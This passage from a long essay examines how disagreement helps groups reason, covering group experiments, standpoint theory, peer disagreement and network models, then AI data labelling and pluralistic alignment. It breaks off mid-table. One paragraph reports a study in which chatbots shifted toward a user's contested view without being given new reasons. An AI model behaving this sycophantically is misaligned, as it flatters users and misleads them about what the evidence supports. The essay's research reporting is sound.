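The outsiders brought no more new information than the other newcomers and didn't ask tougher questions, so the improvement did not come from their ideas. The researchers attribute it to the original members who found that they agreed with the outsider. In *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, an earlier version of the work, Liljenquist, Phillips and Neale (2003) argued that siding with an outsider threatens people's ties to their own group, and that people protect those ties by concentrating on the task and arguing for their opinion on its merits.

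According to Fazelpour and Fleisher, people tend to assume that others who resemble them share their knowledge, so they don't bother to say it. They also hide their doubts to show that they belong. In a mixed group, they expect differences, prepare for disagreement and explain more. Mixing helps the group only if people feel free to speak, and it can also cause friction and misunderstanding.

A newer experiment suggests that outsiders may help a group to think without getting a fair hearing. Sydney Phlegar and colleagues published it in June 2026, and the news site Silicon Canals described the details. Two strangers chatted online for five minutes before a third person joined them, and the three then had ten minutes to choose a pilot. One of them held facts showing that the seemingly weakest candidate was the best. When one of the original pair held those facts, 28.7 per cent of teams chose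 correctly, compared with 15 per cent when the newcomer held them. The researchers also told some participants that they had scored highly on a made-up test of insight into people. Teams did somewhat better when a supposed high scorer held the facts (23.5 per cent against 16), but the difference was too uncertain to establish an effect.

With 370 teams, this experiment was larger than that of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, but the researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and typed chat between strangers differs from a meeting of colleagues. The two newcomer studies also differ in what they measured. Phillips and her co-authors compared outsiders with insiders, whereas Phlegar and colleagues varied who held the crucial facts, and neither study included groups without a newcomer. Their results are compatible if a newcomer's presence makes old members explain themselves more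 carefully to one another while they continue to overlook what the newcomer knows. A group that adds one outsider and changes nothing else could therefore benefit somewhat but still miss the most useful information that person has.

### Arguing as a division of labour

Besides getting people to share what they already know, disagreement can help them reason better from facts that everyone has. The standard demonstration uses a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In a version given by Times Higher Education, four cards show E, K, 2 and 7, and people must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

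The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Most people choose E and 2, but the rule allows consonants to have even numbers, so nothing behind the 2 could break it. According to *Reasoning as a social competence*, only about 10 per cent of people solve the standard version alone. Training in logic and offers of money make little difference. But in some experiments, about 80 per cent of groups solved it after discussion.

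In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. People are therefore biased and rather lazy when they look for reasons for their own opinion, but much more demanding about an opponent's reasons. This is a serious weakness in someone thinking alone, because nobody examines the arguments that person finds convincing. In a group that disagrees, each side looks for evidence for its own view and checks the other side's evidence. Together they find and check more evidence than they would if each person tried to do both jobs impartially.

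In the recorded discussions, most people changed their minds only after someone had shown them why they were wrong, which doesn't fit the explanation that one clever member solves the puzzle and the rest copy. Copying also couldn't account for a success rate of 80 per cent. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of solving the puzzle, the chance that a group of five contains at least one solver is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, so groups would fall short even if solvers always persuaded everyone else. In some groups nobody began with the right answer, and the members reached it by combining the correct parts of several wrong ones.

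Mercier later wrote that the more opinions conflict, the more time people spend evaluating arguments rather than producing them. If everyone agrees from the start, each person adds another reason for the shared opinion, nobody checks those reasons, and the group becomes more confident without learning anything that could have changed its mind.

The Wason results are the clearest evidence that argument improves reasoning, but the puzzle has an answer that people can recognise once somebody explains it. Few people who understand why the 7 matters continue to defend the 2. But in a dispute over whether to close a school, each side can fully understand the other's argument and remain unconvinced. Mercier and Sperber's claim about evolution is much harder to test than their claim about how people argue, but the case for letting people disagree depends only on the second claim.

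### Politically mixed editors on Wikipedia

Feng Shi and colleagues looked for similar benefits outside the laboratory in a 2019 study of Wikipedia. The sociologist James Evans, the study's senior author, explained in Scientific American's *The Wisdom of Crowds Requires the Political Left and Right to Work Together* that they estimated editors' politics from how much each had contributed to articles associated with the left or the right. A survey of editors showed that these estimates were informative but imprecise, predicting a little over a third of what the researchers wanted to know about how people voted and described their own politics.

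Wikipedia articles whose editors had more varied politics tended to be of higher quality. Editors defend their changes on each article's "talk page". When left-leaning and right-leaning editors were in balance, they used less abusive language and argued for longer. Abuse usually ended a discussion quickly. Sometimes senior editors then locked the article so that only they could change it, and its quality fell sharply.

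The balance between the two sides seems important. If one conservative faces thirty liberals, the thirty can outlast her, but when neither side can win by numbers, both have to find sources and arguments that satisfy the site's rules. Wikipedia's policies, much like Longino's public standards, gave the editors a common basis for settling disputes, which equal numbers alone would not have provided.

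Shi and colleagues observed editors who had chosen what to work on, so they can't show that political variety caused the improvement. A prominent topic may attract both a wider range of editors and more conscientious ones. Evans also said that polarisation lowered the quality of some articles. The study is valuable mainly because it found the expected pattern among people writing for the public, often about subjects on which they strongly disagreed.

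### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theorists make a more specific claim about whom to include. From the 1980s, feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding argued that people who experience oppression can come to understand parts of society better than those who benefit from it. Fazelpour and Fleisher summarise the theory in three theses.

According to the situated knowledge thesis, what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. Their situation affects both what they experience and the concepts and skills they use to make sense of it. A night cleaner, for instance, may learn to tell from small signs which managers it is unsafe to be alone with, a skill the managers themselves have never needed.

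According to the achievement thesis, people gain a standpoint by reflecting together on a group's circumstances and resisting the oppression they find; belonging to the group is not enough. Women in Ithaca, New York, did this in 1975, when they compared their experiences at work and began to call what had happened to them "sexual harassment". Each already knew what her own boss had done, but together they saw a pattern, and the name let others see it too. Because a standpoint takes this work, some members of a group lack it, and people outside the group can gain it by taking part.

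According to the epistemic advantage thesis, people who have a marginalised group's standpoint are often better placed to know about certain subjects. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of a Black woman in the United States who recognises that the apparent compliment "Strong Black Woman" can be a harmful stereotype. The thesis doesn't imply that she knows more about chemistry, or even about every form of racism.

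One objection to the claim of advantage is that oppression deprives people of schooling, free time and access to officials, so it may leave them knowing less, as Dewey observed about poverty. Standpoint theorists can accept this, because they claim an advantage only on particular subjects. A cleaner may know more than her manager about how he treats his staff and less about the company's accounts. But it is hard to decide where the advantage ends, because her knowledge and the manager's both matter to a subject such as "how the company works".

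Another objection to standpoint theory is that if what people know depends on their social position, so does the judgement that one position is better than another, and it is unclear who could make that judgement fairly. Standpoint theorists can answer that positions can be compared by how well the people in them predict and explain events. For example, if women who discussed harassment could foresee which complaints a company would ignore, others could check those forecasts without sharing their standpoint.

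The achievement thesis also creates a problem of definition. If people count as having a standpoint only when they understand their oppression correctly, the advantage is true by definition and gives no reason to expect insight from any actual person. To avoid this, theorists have to identify a standpoint by the process that produces it and treat the advantage as something to test. But members of the same group can reflect together in good faith and still reach opposite conclusions, for example about whether the police protect them.

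Even people who accept the theory need to work out who has the relevant standpoint. Flanigan (2022) points out that this is difficult online, where listeners often know little about a speaker's background. She thinks speakers can easily help by including such information in their public profiles. This would tell listeners which group a speaker belongs to, but under the achievement thesis they would also need to know whether the speaker has taken part in the group's reflection, which a profile rarely reveals.

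Jingyi Wu's 2022 computer model shows how a marginalised group could come to know more than a dominant one. In the model, members of the dominant group ignore evidence from the marginalised group, while the marginalised group learns from everybody. Its members then tend to form more accurate beliefs because they have more evidence. The advantage can therefore arise without any special insight, from a difference in who listens to whom. But Wu built that difference into the model, so someone applying it to a real workplace would have to show, for example, that the managers really ignore the cleaners.

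People can reject the stronger theses of standpoint theory and still have reason to listen to those with different evidence. Fazelpour and Fleisher endorse standpoint theory but note that feminist empiricists explain many of the same cases with differences in evidence alone. On that weaker view, a company that never asks its cleaners about harassment misses evidence, whether or not the cleaners have reached a better understanding of harassment. The weaker view supports including the cleaners, but not giving their judgement extra weight when they disagree with others.

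### What the fact of disagreement tells people

Someone's disagreement can be informative even if they give no reasons. Philosophers distinguish first-order evidence, which bears directly on a question, from higher-order evidence, which concerns how reliable one's own evidence or reasoning is. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill equally, and each works out the share in her head. One gets £43 and the other £45. The second friend's answer gives the first a reason to think she may have miscalculated, though it adds no information about the food they ordered.

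Suppose also that each friend is right nine times in ten, that their mistakes are independent, and that when both are wrong they get different answers. There is a 9 per cent chance that only the first friend is right, the same chance that only the second is right, and a 1 per cent chance that both are wrong. When they find that they disagree, the chance that the first friend is right therefore falls from 90 per cent to 9 out of 19, or about 47 per cent.

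The friends in this example are epistemic peers, which means they have roughly equal evidence and ability. Conciliationists hold that people should become less confident when they discover that a peer disagrees with them, and some conciliationists say people should give a peer's view as much weight as their own. Defenders of the steadfast view hold that people may keep their belief unchanged. Other philosophers take positions in between and say the right response depends on the case.

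The main dispute is about which reasons would justify the first friend in keeping her answer. A conciliationist thinks she needs an independent reason to suspect that the second friend made the mistake, such as having seen him drink a bottle of wine. She can't just point to her own calculation, since its reliability is in doubt. A steadfast philosopher replies that if she calculated correctly, his error doesn't weaken her calculation's support for £43. Others hold that the same evidence can reasonably support different conclusions, so a disagreement needn't mean that anyone has made a mistake. This is more plausible when people disagree about a poet's intentions than when they disagree about a bill.

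Conciliationism also implies that its defenders should be less sure of it, because many capable philosophers reject it. The view could still be true, but it is hard to hold with much confidence.

In practice, people seldom know whether their opponents are peers. Lougheed thinks the problem remains, because someone who can't tell whether an opponent is better or worse informed has no basis for assuming that the opponent is worse informed. In such cases it helps to ask why others disagree. Ten people who read the same article give little more evidence than one. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that their agreement deserves more weight if they reached the same conclusion by different methods. It also matters whether dissenters relied on the same source or reached their view by different methods.

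### Semmelweis and the value of not giving way

If everyone became less confident whenever they met disagreement, a group might lose the people willing to defend an unpopular idea. Lougheed therefore argues that inquirers can rationally keep a well-supported belief despite disagreement if they reasonably expect this to bring epistemic benefits later. His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who looked for the cause of childbed fever. Semmelweis linked the disease to medical students who examined corpses before delivering babies. He ordered them to wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and cases in his division fell to 1.27 per cent. Most of the profession rejected his explanation, and he couldn't prove it because nobody could yet detect the bacteria responsible.

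Lougheed thinks Semmelweis was right to remain steadfast, because if he had given way to his colleagues he probably wouldn't have written his book or defended hand-washing so vigorously. Someone might object that Semmelweis was justified simply because he read the evidence correctly. Lougheed answers that we know this only in hindsight. At the time, Semmelweis had no independent way of showing that he, rather than nearly everyone else, had judged the evidence well.

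The example shows that medicine benefited from the doctor's persistence, but not that he had to be so certain. Washing hands took little effort and the disease killed many women, so he would have had good reason to keep campaigning for a trial even if he had given the idea only a one in five chance of being right. Lougheed may still be right about psychology, since people who think they are probably wrong often lose heart. But his choice of examples, which include Galileo and Darwin, is a problem because historians remember the stubborn scientists who turned out to be right, and far more may have been stubborn and wrong.

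The philosopher Miriam Solomon judges rationality mainly at the level of the community, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A scientist who clings to a theory against the balance of evidence may be irrational, but may also keep others from forgetting the results that only that theory explains. The community can therefore gain from a belief that its holder should have doubted. This supports protecting dissenters and funding some of their work, but it doesn't give any dissenter a reason to think that he is right.

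### Pretended dissent and visible diversity

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate because real dissenters are uncomfortable to work with. Mill recommended inventing an opponent's arguments where no opponent exists. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with real dissenters in experiments published in 2001. People produced more and better solutions when they faced someone who really held the minority opinion than when they faced a role-player. One likely reason is that people can dismiss a role-player's objections as part of the exercise. They also have nothing to gain by trying to persuade someone who already agrees with them, whereas a real dissenter will still disagree after the meeting unless somebody answers her.

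An appointed critic may still be better than none. Someone checking a contract for errors can find a wrong date whether or not she thinks the deal is good. But Mill also said that people should hear objections from those who believe them, and the experiments support that advice more than his advice to invent opponents.

Organisations also try to get the benefits of dissent by recruiting people from different backgrounds. In 2024, Lukas Wallrich and colleagues combined the results of hundreds of studies of team diversity. On average, teams with more demographic, professional or cognitive diversity performed slightly better, but the correlations were below 0.1, which means that differences in diversity accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance. The link was somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks, which fits Fazelpour and Fleisher's view that diversity matters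 little for routine work.

This doesn't contradict the experiments on dissent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed a task that a group could solve only by pooling facts, whereas many real teams know the right method and mainly need to carry it out. Mixing ages or professions also doesn't guarantee disagreement. If the new members keep quiet, or the others ignore them, as happened to many of Phlegar's newcomers, their different knowledge doesn't help. Friction may also offset some of the benefit of hearing more ideas. Still, the small average gives anyone deciding whom to hire little reason to expect a more varied team to do noticeably better, unless there is some reason to think that its members know different things and will say so.

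### How long disagreement should last

Even useful disagreement must eventually end if people are to act on what they learn. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied the timing with computer models of scientists who learn from their own results and one another's.

A group of doctors might know that an old treatment cures half of their patients but be unsure about a new one, which really cures 60 per cent. Each doctor uses whichever treatment seems better, then shares the results and adjusts her beliefs. If one doctor tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is about a one in six chance that four or fewer recover, which would make the better treatment look worse. If all the doctors hear this result at once while they still have little other evidence, they may all go back to the old treatment and stop collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

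Zollman compared networks in which every scientist hears from all the others with networks in which scientists have fewer contacts, such as a ring, where each hears only from two neighbours. The ring was slower to reach agreement but more likely to agree on the truth, because unlucky results spread slowly and some scientists kept testing the better option in the meantime.

Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers. Doctors had considered a bacterial cause long before they accepted it, but in 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs. Most researchers concluded that acid caused ulcers. Decades later, a different staining method revealed *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that causes many ulcers. Zollman suggests that if the negative result had spread more slowly, some researchers might have pursued the bacterial hypothesis long enough to find better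 evidence.

In a 2010 paper, Zollman showed that strong initial beliefs can have the same benefit as limited communication. Scientists who start out very confident in different theories continue to test both, even when they see all the results. But when he combined stubborn scientists with sparse communication, they disagreed indefinitely instead of settling on the truth. He concluded that science needs "transient diversity", which lasts long enough for people to gather good evidence and ends as they accept it. On this account, Semmelweis's persistence was useful because other doctors could eventually test his claims. If they had all been as stubborn as he was and had heard nothing of one another's results, they might never have agreed.

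Sarita Rosenstock, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner showed in 2017 that the benefit of slower communication in the model disappears when there are more scientists or when the options differ more in quality. A handful of doctors comparing two treatments with nearly equal cure rates can easily give up on the better one too soon, so they have reason to let some colleagues persist with the less popular choice. If hundreds of doctors are testing a treatment that works far better than the old one, they will almost certainly discover this even if they share all their results, so slowing their communication would only make patients wait longer for the better treatment.

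## How AI research came to treat disagreement as a matter of representation

Zollman's doctors and the students choosing a pilot could learn from their disagreements because they exchanged results or arguments. The people who supply data for AI systems seldom can, because they usually label examples alone and a program combines their answers afterwards. For decades, researchers treated the differences between those answers mainly as mistakes. In the early 2020s, a growing number began to treat them as differences in view among people whom AI systems ought to represent. Fazelpour and Fleisher think this change still neglected the possibility that some of those who disagree know something the others don't.

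### Disagreement as error

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe a longstanding approach in which researchers collect several labels for each example and combine them to recover a single correct answer, the "ground truth". Collecting several labels made sense because some annotators rush, misread the instructions or submit nonsense. Researchers also used agreement between annotators as a sign that the labels were good.

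Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each call a tenth of all posts threats, and they agree on 90 per cent of posts. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a widely used statistic, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In this example, it is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.27 for a well-known set of Reddit comments labelled by emotion and 0.46 for a set of posts labelled for hate speech. Such figures show that annotators disagree, but not whether they were careless, understood the task differently or held different views.

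Majority voting removes the disagreement by giving each annotator one vote. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method that also estimates how often each annotator errs. It starts with a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority answers, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

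This method can overrule a majority. Two annotators called the message to the councillor a threat, and three did not. Suppose the method estimates that the two are each right 95 per cent of the time and the three are each right 60 per cent of the time, whichever label is correct. If both labels seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the message is a threat are (0.95 ÷ 0.05)² ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.4)³, or about 107 to 1.

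But the method infers the truth from the labels alone. If the two annotators regularly recognise local threats that the other three miss, they may look unreliable because they often disagree with the others. Dawid and Skene's model improves on majority voting when annotators make independent mistakes, but it can do harm when a minority is better informed.

### Labels as the views of different people

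*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites evidence that disagreement depends on who the annotators are, and so is not only random error. Waseem (2016) found that feminist and anti-racist activists differed systematically from crowd workers about what counted as hate speech. Patton and colleagues (2019) found that people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students.

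Mostafazadeh Davani and her co-authors therefore trained a language model to predict each annotator's answer, using a shared core that learned from all the data and a separate output for each person. They tested it on about 27,700 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech, and on Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled for emotions. Taking the majority of the predicted answers worked at least as well as training on majority labels. The spread of the predictions also showed where people were likely to disagree, so developers could send those posts to a human moderator.

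Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave several reasons for keeping the individual labels, including that majority voting limits the representation of minority views and can produce inconsistent data. If one group of annotators finds a phrase offensive and another group, labelling a different post, does not, the same phrase will be labelled hate speech in one post and harmless in the other. The model is then trained on contradictory labels, even though no single annotator was inconsistent.

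In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) made representation the central question by asking whose voices a machine-learning system should learn from. Their system also predicts each annotator's answer, but it lets the person deploying it choose a jury. A moderator might ask for six men and six women, divided evenly among four ethnic groups, and the system predicts how such a jury would vote on a new comment. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

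When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries for judging toxic comments, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as were implicit in a large existing dataset. Their choices changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The make-up of the jury therefore affects the outcome, but the study could not show that the new classifications were more accurate, because it had no standard of toxicity apart from people's judgements. Gordon and colleagues thought much of this disagreement was impossible to resolve, and wanted developers to choose openly between groups because taking a majority vote hides that choice.

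By 2024 this research was known as perspectivism, and Fleisig and colleagues examined its assumptions as well as those of the older approach. They warned that demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement. In one study of hate speech, annotators' race helped predict their labels, as did their use of social media and their opinion on whether toxic content is a problem, but gender and education did not. In another case, image labellers in Venezuela made apparent errors because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. A jury with the right mix of ages and ethnic groups could still miss such differences in social media use, opinion and language.

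### Pluralistic alignment

Chatbots broadened the question of representation. Developers commonly adjust a language model by asking people which of its answers they prefer and training it to produce more like those. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) points out that this method often relies on aggregated preferences and may therefore build in a consensus that many users don't share. Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems reflect or serve people whose values and views differ.

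*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) supplied this research with ratings of chatbots' answers by 1,500 people from many countries. They included samples chosen to match the censuses of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds and rated answers that were often on controversial subjects, and the dataset links each rating to the rater's profile. The researchers did not tell participants what a good answer was, because they wanted to record differences of opinion. They hoped to prevent chatbots from expressing a single set of values or flattening cultural differences.

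*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguished three forms of pluralism. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the range of reasonable answers, so a user who asks about assisted dying would read the main arguments on each side. A "steerably pluralistic" model can adopt a particular perspective on request, such as that of a Catholic or a libertarian. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives answers in the same proportions as a chosen population. If 60 per cent of that population supported assisted dying, the model would answer in favour about 60 per cent of the time. The roadmap also presents evidence that standard training may make models worse at matching a population's distribution of answers.

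Researchers can judge a model's steerable or distributional pluralism without asking which side has better evidence. If a population is badly misinformed, a model that matches it perfectly will reproduce the misinformation. Overton pluralism requires some judgement about evidence, because somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. But all three forms treat existing disagreement as something for a model to display or reproduce, and none of them gives the people who disagree a way to learn from one another.

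### Fazelpour and Fleisher's argument

Fazelpour and Fleisher call it "perspectival homogenization" when some part of an AI system's design, testing or alignment unjustifiably excludes or weakens relevant disagreement. A majority vote excludes the minority's answers, while a weighted average may keep them but give them little influence. Homogenization can also begin before any labeling, if a company recruits people who all know the same things.

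The term applies to how a single system is made. It differs from "outcome homogenization", in which many AI systems across society make similar decisions, for example because they share a model. Two companies could each ignore the minority among their annotators and still build moderation systems that make different mistakes, because their majorities came from different countries.

Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to look for this problem throughout a project as well as in the finished system. Different teams, often in different organisations, collect the data, train the model and test it. The team that collects the data can decide how to handle disagreement among annotators but may never learn how that decision affected users. Correcting the finished model is also a poor remedy if the problem began with an unsuitable sample of people.

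The definition covers only "relevant" disagreement, so developers need a way to tell which disagreements matter. Fazelpour and Fleisher base their answer on research into diverse groups, standpoint theory, argument and higher-order evidence. They conclude that a better formula for combining votes often isn't enough. Suppose someone testing a chatbot notices that one of its answers, combined with a public database, would reveal a person's identity. If she works alone and can only mark the answer "unsafe", her colleagues can't learn from her and the company may discard her mark as an outlier. Asking testers for their reasons, or letting them see one another's, would make her knowledge available.

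The argument also changes what it means to include marginalised people. Belonging to a marginalised group doesn't by itself give someone a standpoint, so Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have one.

They argue that existing research treats disagreement as important mainly in "subjective" tasks, and for ethical or political reasons. In their reconstruction, people assume that an objective question has one right answer, so disagreement about it can only be noise. Where a question has no right answer, people take disagreement seriously because fairness requires everyone's participation. Neither assumption accounts for disagreement that helps people find the right answer.

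They offer little evidence for this diagnosis, as with their claim about political theorists. They give no count of papers. As evidence of the restriction to subjective tasks, they cite Fleisig and colleagues and one example from pluralistic alignment. But Fleisig and colleagues list that restriction among the assumptions of the older approach and credit perspectivists with challenging it. They also say their own paper is not a comprehensive review.

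### Comparing the stated reasons

The diagnosis makes one claim about tasks and another about reasons, and a paper can fit one without fitting the other. It also needs checking against later work. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, criticise pluralistic alignment for judging a model by its answers across all users. A chatbot could express a wide range of views overall while telling each user that they are right. They want chatbots to acknowledge that a view is contested, point out conflicts between values, and change position only when someone gives a good reason. They call this last behaviour "repair".

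In their test, a user stated a contested view, asked for guidance and then insisted on the view without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81 per cent of 100. Human coders judged 18 per cent of Claude's revisions and 11 per cent of GPT-4o's to be principled. These judgements are less informative than how often the models moved, because the users had given no new reason to revise and the coders had to count unclear cases as capitulation. The researchers also wrote the conversations themselves, and both models are now old.

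The table compares this paper with the five works already described and sorts their reasons for valuing disagreement by whether those reasons would still apply if everyone knew the right answer.

| Paper | Reason for keeping disagreement | Kind of reason | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues | Majority votes hide minority views, make labels inconsistent and conceal uncertainty | Both | "Subjective" tasks, such as detecting hate speech |
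| Gordon and colleagues | Developers should choose openly whose labels count | Mainly political | Contested tasks, including medical diagnosis |
| Fleisig and colleagues | It can improve performance and calibration, expose unclear tasks and bring out minority voices | Both | Labelling in general |
| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | Chatbots should not express one set of values or one culture | Political | Mainly controversial and value-laden questions |
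| *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* | AI should serve people with different values and perspectives | Political | Mainly questions on which people's values differ |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Conflicts of value should stay visible, and models should change position only for good reasons | Mainly political | Mainly contested values, with some factual disputes |

Only PRISM and the roadmap fit both parts of the diagnosis. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues limit themselves to subjective tasks but give epistemic reasons as well as the political one. Gordon and colleagues go beyond subjective tasks to include medical diagnosis and misinformation, but they ask mainly whose voice should count. Fleisig and colleagues fit neither part. Vishwarupe and colleagues draw on political and ethical philosophers, including Rawls, to argue that conflicts of value should remain visible, but their demand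 that models respond to reasons is partly epistemic.

The diagnosis is therefore too strong if it means that AI researchers never give epistemic reasons. The weaker claim that they underrate some of these reasons is more plausible. Most of the epistemic benefits in the table concern predicting what annotators will say, or how much they will differ. A model can do this very well without anyone finding out which annotators were right. Fleisig and colleagues come closest to addressing who was right. They observe that an annotator who is far from the average may belong to the affected community and know more about the example than the others, in which case the average needs correcting.

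Six papers chosen for their prominence can't show what is typical. The nearest thing to a survey is *The Consensus Trap* by Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who screened nearly 31,000 papers from seven conferences and analysed 346 about data labelling, all published between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that developers still commonly treat annotators as "noisy sensors" and disagreement as something to remove. But they grouped the papers by theme and did not count how many gave each reason for keeping disagreement. More than half of the 346 came from two conferences on how people use computers, and they applied a stricter filter to papers from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

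The review's own argument does not fit the diagnosis well. Munir and colleagues write mostly about justice, and object that majority voting silences marginalised people. They also argue that valid data requires treating annotators' knowledge justly, citing a study in which people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowd workers. Like several of the other papers, the review gives an epistemic reason but devotes much less attention to it than to the political one.

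The older framing also persists. *Beyond Majority Voting*, published in May 2026, attributes varied answers in subjective tasks to annotators' social and demographic backgrounds. *Whose Alignment?*, published the same month, applies the roadmap's idea of steerable pluralism to organisations with different policies, and again treats plurality as a matter of whose values a model follows.

### Diversity of people and diversity of answers

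In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar reach a conclusion about AI research on diversity that is close to Fazelpour and Fleisher's on a related subject. They divide this research into work on demographic groups, on cultures and their values, and on political positions. In their view, all of it is mainly about whether a system represents groups adequately. They propose also measuring epistemic diversity, which they define as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model offers.

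A model can represent every group and still do badly on this measure. Suppose three groups of farmers each know several ways to keep pests off a crop. A chatbot that mentions one method from each group treats the groups equally but leaves out most of the methods they know.

Kirsten and colleagues tested ten language models, the newest from late 2025. They asked each model for short texts in various formats, such as a poem or a biography, about a well-known member of one of six professions, and collected 100 answers to each request. They then compared the people named in the answers with Wikipedia's lists.

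| Profession | People on the Wikipedia list | Named by any model | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Composer | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 77 | 24% |

These shares make the models look narrower than they are, because the requests were for well-known people and few of the nearly 5,000 composers on Wikipedia's list are well known. The repetition within each model is better evidence of narrowness. When given the same request ten times, each model produced an average of only 1.9 to 4 different valid names. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its articles on a well-known physicist. In a separate test, models asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes kept returning Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least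 200 others.

Asking the models for different answers increased variety, while making their output more random had little effect. When a user kept requesting a different person, ten answers contained 8.2 valid names on average, compared with 2.9 when the researchers repeated the original request. But a student who doesn't know that other proofs exist has no reason to ask for them.

Kirsten and colleagues independently support the view that AI researchers think about diversity mainly in terms of groups. Like Fazelpour and Fleisher, however, they rely on selected examples rather than a count of papers, and they had a reason to emphasise the gap their own measure fills. Their results also concern variety rather than disagreement. For example, two proofs of the same theorem don't conflict, and someone who writes about Marie Curie doesn't contradict someone who writes about Einstein.

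Their review cites Fazelpour and Fleisher alongside work on aligning models with different cultural values to avoid homogenization and "algorithmic monocultures". But Fazelpour and Fleisher argue mainly about knowledge, and they distinguish their concern from monoculture. The citation shows that even researchers who want more attention to knowledge can treat an argument about it as one about representation.

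### Why the epistemic reasons received less attention

Published research gives a better explanation of why developers discard disagreement than of why its defenders appeal to representation. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Kapania and colleagues, who found that practitioners confused diversity with bias. Bias ordinarily means prejudice, but in statistics it means a systematic difference from the true value, for which developers often substitute the average answer. Developers who confuse the two meanings will regard anyone who often departs from the average as a bad annotator.

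Fleisig and colleagues also point to pressure to collect data quickly and to machine-learning researchers' habit of avoiding explicit positions on what a system ought to do. Munir and colleagues add that many AI teams fear subjective judgements will make their results harder to reproduce. They also say that organisations give data work low status, so few people record the choices that went into it. All these causes have some support in studies of practitioners or published papers, but they would suppress both political and epistemic reasons.

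The explanations for the emphasis on representation are inferences. One is that the failures that first drew attention harmed particular groups. For example, researchers found that toxicity detectors wrongly flagged posts in African American English. This was a failure of accuracy, but people noticed it as an injustice to a group, and the natural remedy was to give that group more say. The available data may have reinforced this response. Datasets often record annotators' age, gender or ethnicity but seldom their reasons, so researchers can study who disagreed much more easily than what the annotators knew.

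Calling a task "subjective" may also have made the new approach easier to accept. A researcher could keep every annotator's view in a study of hate speech without challenging colleagues who wanted one correct label for a medical scan. That would explain why epistemic arguments remained rare outside subjective tasks, but nobody quoted in these papers describes making such a compromise.

A better-supported explanation is the way researchers test their models. According to Fleisig and colleagues, Barbara Plank found in 2022 that in most perspectivist papers, researchers still judged models against averaged labels. A model can therefore score lower for learning from a minority that was right. If the message to the councillor is labelled "not a threat" in the test data, a model that recognises the threat is marked wrong, even if the message's author later admits it was one. Researchers who use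 such tests can show that they predict the majority better or represent the minority more fully, but not that the minority knew more. Showing that requires evidence of the right answer that doesn't come from the annotators' votes, which is hard to find for hate speech, where much of this research began.

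## What disagreement is worth in AI tasks that have a right answer

Evidence of the right answer is easier to find when annotators read medical scans, or check whether a sentence supports a factual claim, than when they judge hate speech. Fazelpour and Fleisher think AI researchers treat disagreement in tasks like the first two as error, and so undervalue it. Much of it is error, but how the errors are spread across a set of labels is useful information, and sometimes annotators in the minority have noticed something that the others would accept if they heard about it.

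### What a split vote is worth

Suppose five annotators label each item in a dataset with one of two labels. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, they err independently, and both labels are equally likely beforehand. Each vote for a label multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. After a 5–0 vote, the odds are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the chance that the majority is right is 98.6 per cent. After a 3–2 vote, two votes on each side cancel out and one remains, so the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single annotator. If the dataset stores only the majority label, its users can't tell whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2.

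| Vote | Items out of 1,000 | Wrong majority labels | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 171 | 2 | 98.6% |
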